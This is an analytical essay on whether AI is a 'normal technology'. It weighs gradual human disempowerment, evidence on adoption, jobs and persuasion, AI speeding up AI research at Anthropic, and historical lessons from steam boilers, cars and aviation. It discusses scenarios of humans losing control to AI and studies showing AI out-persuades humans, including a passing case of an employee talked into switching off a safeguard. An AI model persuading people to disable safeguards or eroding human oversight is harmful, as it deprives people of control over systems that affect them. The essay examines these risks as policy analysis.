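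Goodwill and law also lead institutions to serve people, but institutions that depend on people's work have a reason to serve them even when goodwill is weak. Replacing that work with AI removes this reason. Losses in one area also make losses in another more likely. Citizens with less money have less political influence, and a government they influence less has less reason to protect their incomes.

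This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it, because each decision that leads to it can be sensible for the person who makes it. A minister who uses AI to draft a law may get a better law sooner, and a company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that automates.

For example, a state might collect $100 billion a year in taxes, with $60 billion from wages, $20 billion from spending and $20 billion from company profits. Schools and hospitals partly pay for themselves, because healthy, educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If half the workforce went on strike for a month, the treasury would lose $2.5 billion in wage taxes, and much of the economy would stop.

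Machines then take over most of the work. The state still collects $100 billion, but now $5 billion comes from wages, $10 billion from spending and $85 billion from companies that run AI. The same strike now costs the state about $0.2 billion in wage taxes and stops hardly any work. One company that pays $30 billion of the total can threaten to move abroad. Citizens keep the vote and their legal rights. But when money is short, the finance minister risks far less revenue by cutting school funding than by annoying that company. If machines also do most police and army work, the government needs fewer people's cooperation to enforce its decisions.

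*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend largely on oil revenue. It says most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Correcting the error makes the example fit the argument better, because Saudis can be comfortable and still have very little say in who governs them. However, the source of a state's revenue doesn't settle how it treats its people. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and a fully automated state might not need its own to.

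### Whether people would keep their power anyway

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this concern. They list mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones. They say their emphasis is roughly the same as Kasirzadeh's, except that her account still relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They consider such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

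Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and harsh working conditions but also provoked political movements against them. The comparison doesn't fully answer the worry about gradual disempowerment. Factory workers won concessions partly because factories couldn't run without them, and the worry is that AI will take away that advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that more and more jobs will consist of directing AI is a better reply, because employers and governments would then still need people.

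Other critics expect people to keep control through ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that their pay would fall to subsistence level, and governments could tax whatever remained. People with money would also decide which films and ideas reached an audience. The post predicts that a small group of people would end up with the wealth and power. It argues that the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to compete so fiercely that they lose control themselves, especially if honest AI advisers are warning them.

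The post, which is presented as rough notes, includes a guess that disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is little reassurance to most people, because if a few hundred owners kept their power, humanity would technically still be in charge but billions of people would have lost their say.

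In a more hopeful version, everyone lives on returns from the machines' work, as retired people live on savings. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that this could happen but argues that ownership is not enough to secure it. One reason for doubt is that property is secure only if courts and police protect it, and the officials who run them today are human and expect to retire too.

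Political power doesn't come only from work, however. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, calls people empowered if they have a say in the political order, as voters do and serfs in the Russian Empire did not. He suggests that power has often belonged to groups with weapons, solidarity and the ability to act together. The theory of gradual disempowerment has trouble explaining the serfs, who had no say even though the empire relied on their labour. Work seems to give people power only when they can withhold it together, and retired voters have considerable influence without working. The theory therefore has to show that people would also lose their other sources of influence. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds a similar gap in arguments about sudden takeover, which tend to show that AI could gain vast power without showing that people would lose theirs.

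People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat the public as onlookers. Their scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows the process. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections might soften the shock, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less plausible.

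The Luddites lost, though, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to keep any later revolt in check. The screenwriters had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while the people resisting are still needed.

That makes it risky to rely on another argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Even an obvious problem can be hard to reverse. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* gives the example of American motorways that destroyed the neighbourhoods they cut through.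 Everyone can see the damage, but the roads can't be removed because too many people now depend on them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case against its own view, and the result is more convincing than expected. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI products that flatter their users and play down the long-term danger. Most people prefer these products and take warnings as attacks on their status. Those who want honest AI become a shrinking minority, partly because they are less willing to start AI companies.

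### Whether a slow loss of control is a catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, writes that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". A loss of control spread over 50 years might contain no such moment. But speed seems a poor test of whether a loss of control is an existential catastrophe. If people could never regain control, losing it slowly would leave their descendants no better off than losing it suddenly.

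Permanence is a better test, though much harder to apply. Sienicki and Sienicki require both that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and that they have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, since many populations have lived under rulers they couldn't influence and later removed them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that deciding which kinds of influence matter, and whose, involves value judgements.

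*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Narayanan, by contrast, thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire people would be dystopian no matter how well the systems behaved. Handing decisions to AI becomes a catastrophe in the relevant sense only if people can't take those decisions back. A patient who follows a doctor's advice hasn't lost control, because the patient can find another doctor.

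### What would show that it is happening

Labour's share of income is an obvious measure, since it should fall as machines replace paid work. In the United States it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), the lowest since records began in 1947 and down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, while profits made up a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

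AI can't explain most of this decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the share began falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). ChatGPT came out two decades later. The share fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, about nine times the average quarterly fall since 2000. But profits also jumped that quarter, and a single quarter isn't enough to show a trend. The share's future direction is also uncertain. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr said that AI might make workers more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes most.

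Even if AI were the cause, the figures would show only that workers were losing income, not that they were losing political influence. More relevant measures would be the share of government revenue that comes from wages, the proportion of AI recommendations that officials overrule, and whether an office could still do its job with its AI system switched off. Nobody seems to publish regular figures on officials' deference to AI.

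Such figures would need careful reading, because an official who accepts good advice may be getting exactly what the public wants. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deference from the kind of disempowerment it studies among ordinary AI users. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win business by charging less, even if their work reflects human values less well. A government that counted only fully automated jobs would miss this effect.

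Researchers also lack an agreed definition of what they are trying to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework and repeats Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities. These include distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the points beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical. Until someone does this work, a falling labour share could mean either a survivable rise in inequality or the early stages of permanent disempowerment.

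The non-apocalyptic view could therefore be wrong that ordinary adjustment will be enough, even if no single disaster is coming. Ordinary adjustment works because people who suffer harm can vote, strike, sue or take their money elsewhere, which forces institutions to respond. Gradual disempowerment would weaken those pressures, making each new problem harder to correct than the last.

Someone can accept this argument without wanting to slow AI down. The Mercatus Center essay argues that human "domestication" by AI is far more plausible than extinction, but it opposes a pause on the grounds that armed forces would carry on while useful commercial products stalled. The argument does favour acting early, because protections will be easiest to secure while employers and governments still need people. How long that lasts depends on how quickly AI takes over people's work.

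## Whether AI is spreading slowly enough for society to adapt

In 2026 the abilities of leading AI systems grew faster than almost anyone had forecast, but national figures for output and employment showed no large effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a gap because they think it takes years for a new ability to lead to products, new habits and reorganised firms. Whether the gap gives society enough time to adapt depends on how long it lasts and on whether the most dangerous uses of AI also require these slow changes.

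### What the best systems can do

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct tests of whether AI can do paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built it mainly by buying samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

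An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects the researchers keep private for testing. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for its Fable 5.2 model in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The top score had doubled about four times in 13 months. In Anthropic's table, two other leading models, its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored roughly 21%, so many firms would get well below the top score from the model they use.

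AI still can't do 41% of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved dealing with other people, physical work or a long wait for results, and their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The evaluators could also compare each result with a professional's version, whereas a real client must judge it without one, which may take much of the skill needed to do the job. But a rise this steep in a single year, on work that people had paid for, is hard to dismiss as a product of artificial tests.

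Few forecasters expected AI to advance so quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel Todd had joined. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

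| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, also above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
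| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None |

The forecasts were worst for mathematics and programming, closer for AI use and revenue, and right about the wider economy. The biggest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

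This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion, but only loosely. Predicting no large economic effect within 18 months was easy, and being right about it is weak support for a forecast of decades. By Todd's account, events have also moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario its critics considered extreme, and revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Anyone who counts on slow progress in AI capabilities is relying on the kind of forecast that has recently been least accurate.

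### How much people use it

The 2025 essay's usage figures are from August 2024, when generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. Todd's figure of 5.7% of work tasks is for the end of 2025. The two aren't strictly comparable, because AI can help with a task that still takes a person nearly as long as before. Together they suggest that use grew quickly but that people still did more than 90% of their work without AI.

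Todd expects AI to help with 12% of work tasks by 2027. If that share then kept doubling every two years, it would reach nearly half by the early 2030s. That would be fast compared with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to bring factories its full benefit. It would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor outright, because using AI for a task is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm around it.

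Spending on AI gives a more recent picture. AI revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world economic output. But according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Two more years of eightfold growth would take $100 billion to $6.4 trillion, around 5% of world output. Growth will probably slow well before that, but AI's small share of the economy today is still poor evidence about its share in 2028.

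Researchers are finding it harder to measure what this use achieves. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, began a trial in August 2025 to learn how much AI tools speed up software developers. The trial needed some work done without AI for comparison, and METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work that way. These developers probably gained the most from AI, so the trial was likely to underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it concluded that the data were unreliable. The refusals themselves show that, in one occupation, AI had gone from an optional tool to one that many people would turn down paid work to keep using.

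### Jobs and young workers

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, but these figures do not resemble mass unemployment. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but not their view of safety. Thompson pointed out that economic growth had been average and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

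A national unemployment rate can miss a change that affects one group. A graduate who can't find a first job in programming may take a job in a shop or stay at university, and so would not count as unemployed. Economists have therefore looked separately at young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative measure, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap can widen because exposed jobs shrink, other jobs grow, or both.

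In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. The two findings are compatible because a firm that expects to need fewer people can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, and a drop in recruitment takes years to show up in the size of the workforce.

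Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The agency found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else was clearly hurting them as well. The causes are difficult to separate because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply.

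The studies conflict less than they first seem to, because hiring can fall everywhere for ordinary economic reasons and fall further where AI does some of the work. That further fall probably varies in size between countries, and 19% may be at the high end. So far there is evidence of harm to people starting their careers, but no sign of general job loss. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, since they expected job losses in particular occupations, but it suggests that some people feel the effects of AI years before the economy as a whole has adjusted.

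### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

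A donation is real behaviour, so it is better evidence than an answer on a questionnaire, but it may not go against the donor's interest. Someone who gives £10 to a hospital charity is poorer, but may be glad of it the next day and do it again. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to an earlier experiment. People who worry about persuasive AI have in mind cases more like a pensioner sending savings to a fraudster, or an employee switching off a safeguard, where the person would have refused if they had fully understood the situation.

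The prediction still holds as worded, but only just. Researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves, so a decisive experiment may never happen, and better evidence may have to come from records of fraud. But the study undermines the broader expectation that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone or anything can be. AI's threefold advantage over professionals in raising money makes it more likely that AI would also have some advantage in deceiving people, and anyone designing controls for AI should probably assume that it does.

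In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. This suggests that the fear of assistants quietly changing a population's politics is exaggerated, although one point could decide a close election. The large effect of open argument is less reassuring, but people know when it is happening and can end the conversation.

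It is not yet clear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is right. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models on its ongoing test, ForecastBench. The trend suggested that the models would match them around the end of 2026. The models have improved a great deal since the report, so it is a poor guide to who is ahead today. Even a tie would not refute the prediction, which fails only if AI clearly beats trained people, particularly teams of them. The superforecasters' poor record at predicting AI progress doesn't settle the question either, because it covers one unusual subject and they weren't competing with a machine.

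### AI that speeds up AI research

Narayanan has said that self-improvement could overturn the normal-technology framework. Two pieces of evidence about self-improvement appeared in the second half of 2026, and at first they seem to conflict.

In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two case studies in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI was probably the main reason.

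METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes mostly from an index that combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

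Lorica (2026) lists several reasons for caution in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

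The most serious problem is that much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration AI caused and whether anything will soon stop it, which are the two most important questions. That trust is more reasonable because METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed the removals.

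Outsiders can't easily check the result against public models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone could suggest a steady trend with one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Checking may get harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

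The case studies and METR's assessment can both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor's agents had to carry out open-ended research and write a paper that experts would accept. Much of the work at an AI company is smaller jobs with checkable results, such as writing code, running an experiment or finding out why a training run failed. AI that does these jobs quickly can double a company's pace while people still choose what to investigate. Narayanan was therefore right that self-improvement would show up first in checkable tasks. But a doubled pace is harder to reconcile with the view that this kind of help doesn't matter much.

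### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power to train it and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, the contribution from better methods must triple, from one unit to three, to double total progress from two units to four. If methods contributed more than half of progress at the start, they would have to speed up somewhat less, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

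Finding better methods takes researchers' work, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula gives

output = L^0.5 × C^0.5

With C unchanged, doubling the output requires four times as much work and tripling it requires nine times as much, because output grows with the square root of work. Cotra then adds an allowance for easy discoveries running out sooner at the faster pace, and arrives at roughly ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

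A calculation that starts instead from code output gives a smaller number. Anthropic reported in a company paper that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa assumed that coding had once taken half of a researcher's time. With that assumption, the same kind of formula gives a speed-up equal to the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

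Part of the difference between 2.8 and ten may be real change over the intervening months, and Kwa counted only AI's help with code. But the estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject how he modelled it. If researchers could use more code only by doing more of their other work, and coding took half their time, even instant coding would at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code is useful by itself or that much of it is worth little. One reader of Kwa's note favoured the second explanation, writing that AI let people test more product ideas but they found good ones about as often as before.

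The figures would matter less if the acceleration were a single step. Cotra worries that it could compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next, and she writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that shortages of computing power, harder problems and the slower parts of research won't slow progress. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the public version.

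Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company's progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In the document for its stock-market launch, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the company's August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

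Anthropic also provides evidence of how long reorganisation takes. According to the company's paper, the amount of code per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when AI started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when AI began to work for longer by itself. Engineers now mostly direct and review the AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that human jobs would change in this way, but they expected the change to take a couple of decades across the economy, and at Anthropic it took about two years. Hospitals and courts won't change that quickly, but the argument in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on their doing so.

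If companies improve AI at twice the old rate, governments have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability, but passing a law or training an inspector still takes as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that most of the economy will change slowly. That may leave enough time to retrain accountants, but perhaps not enough to work out how to supervise a system built in months.

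### Attackers don't have to wait

Slow adoption also offers little protection against people who want to do harm. As Kapoor and Narayanan write in the May 2026 essay, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may spend years on purchasing, legal checks and staff training before it uses AI to write letters to patients, while a criminal can download an open-weight model and start sending fake letters from the hospital the same day.

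Narayanan expects the gap between AI's accuracy and its reliability to hold back honest businesses, but it holds back criminals much less. A hospital can't use a tool that gets one letter in ten wrong, while a fraudster can make money from one that fails 99 times in 100, because failed attempts cost almost nothing and someone else bears the damage.

Slow adoption can even make the danger worse, because the organisations that have to defend themselves, such as hospitals, banks and water companies, take longest to change. If attackers start using a new ability within days and defenders need three years to adopt the tools that counter it, the defenders are exposed for nearly three years. The more firmly Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits hold for ordinary institutions, the longer this exposure lasts.

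They therefore make a separate argument about misuse. It depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on whether societies build resilience in time. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for that resilience.

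## How societies learned to live with earlier dangerous technologies

Governments seldom pay for protection against a new technology before it has hurt people. The normal technology view is compatible with this if people learn from the harm soon enough, and history is partly encouraging. Boilers, cars and airliners killed many people at first and later became much safer. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation among the industries where firms once gained by neglecting safety, because customers and workers bore the consequences and couldn't easily judge the danger. They argue that firms stop competing this way when regulation makes them bear the consequences themselves. Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on software safety, had already drawn lessons for software from early steam engines in a paper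 quoted in the blog post *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*

These histories are a good guide to AI only if whatever made the older technologies safer would also make AI safer. They also show how long people waited for a remedy and how many died in the meantime.

### Steam boilers

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came on 9 June 1816, when the boiler of the *Washington* burst on the Ohio River. The next year a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers before use, as gunmakers tested barrels, and fitting each boat with a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with. The state legislature ignored the panel, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress adopted versions of both ideas in 1852.

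The delay was partly due to disagreement among engineers about why boilers exploded. After an explosion at Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out. Its members blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden one. Many steamboat men had believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler. The work took almost seven years, and few people on the rivers read the results. The report had a separate print run of only 500 copies, and the government didn't circulate a long summary widely until 1849.

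In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. In July, Congress responded with the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, America's first federal safety regulation. It required boiler inspections every six months and made crew members liable to ten years' hard labour if their negligence killed anyone. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But the law set no standard for a sound boiler, and boat owners paid the inspectors' five-dollar fee. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

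In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a law requiring official inspectors to test each passenger steamer's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Inspectors could also put a safety valve beyond the crew's reach. The law capped working pressure and introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how much the two laws helped on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. The table averages their yearly rates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

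| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before federal regulation | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852, mostly under the first law | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 0.2 | 3 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect once they allowed for the fact that boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. The 1852 law did have an effect, with little more than a third as many explosions per mile over the next eight years as the earlier trend predicted.

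Eight years is a short period, and some of the credit may belong to a better pump that spread just before 1852. Older pumps ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning while the water level in the boiler fell, which helps explain why most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The new pump kept working while the boat stood still. Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research did more for safety than government rules did.

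Total deaths can rise even when the risk per mile falls. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. The figures imply that steamboat explosions there killed about 30 people in 1825 and 240 in 1852, even though each mile had become five times safer. Counts vary widely, and *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, gives more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the 1852 law. The same could happen with AI if each use became safer but the number of uses grew even faster.

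The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers, and it did not prevent every disaster on the water. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted ASME's first rules. ASME then wrote a national code, dated 1914, over the protests of some boiler makers. By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states have since written parts of it into law. Effective regulation took 36 years for passenger steamers and almost a century for boilers in general.

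### Cars

In 1925, 18 people died for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled on American roads. By 1997 the rate had fallen to 1.7, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that the rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, about 94% lower than a century earlier.

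Systematic work on car safety began only in the 1960s, after cars had killed more than a million Americans. Until then, officials and manufacturers had mostly blamed drivers. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the federal road safety agency, studied crashes as he would a disease. He looked at the driver, the car and the road before, during and after each crash. Even when a drunk driver is at fault for leaving the road, a guardrail might stop the car, and a collapsible steering column might save the driver's life.

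Two laws in 1966 let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads. Manufacturers added head rests, safety belts and shatter-resistant windscreens, and the death rate, which had risen for five years, was falling by 1970. As with steamboats, regulation wasn't the only cause of improvement, since the rate had already dropped to about 5.5 by 1966. The federal road safety agency credits its vehicle standards with saving more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It estimates that they brought benefits of $17.3 trillion at a cost of about $1 trillion, according to Collision Repair Mag. The agency was assessing its own rules, but its estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 17 for the costs to exceed the benefits.

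People also had to use the remedies. In 1981, more than a decade after manufacturers began fitting safety belts as standard, only about 11% of Americans wore them. The first state law requiring their use came in 1984, and by 1997 the share had risen to 68%.

Learning to live with cars has also meant accepting deaths. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports 4,200 deaths in 1913 and 44,762 in 2023, with deaths per mile rising 15% between 2019 and 2023. When someone says that society will adapt to AI as it adapted to cars, it is fair to ask how many people would die and who they would be.

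### Commercial aviation

Airlines had an early reason to want regulation, because people who were afraid of crashes wouldn't buy tickets. In 1926 Congress gave the government power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. The investigations proved especially valuable. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline resumed flights in March, before anyone knew the cause, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Engineers then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal cracked. The test revealed a weakness that every manufacturer of jet airliners could design against.

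In Boeing's records, American and Canadian jets had roughly 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, fewer than two within about a decade, and around 0.1 in recent years. The first figure is unreliable because jets made few flights that year, but the later fall is not in doubt. The improvement took time, and in 1972 alone airliner accidents still killed more than 2,000 people worldwide.

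In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It can't write regulations or punish anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This leaves investigators free to say that a regulator made a mistake, and it gives witnesses less reason to hide what they know.

The industry also learned from near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers,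 remove the names and circulate the lessons. The regulator agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations if people reported them promptly.

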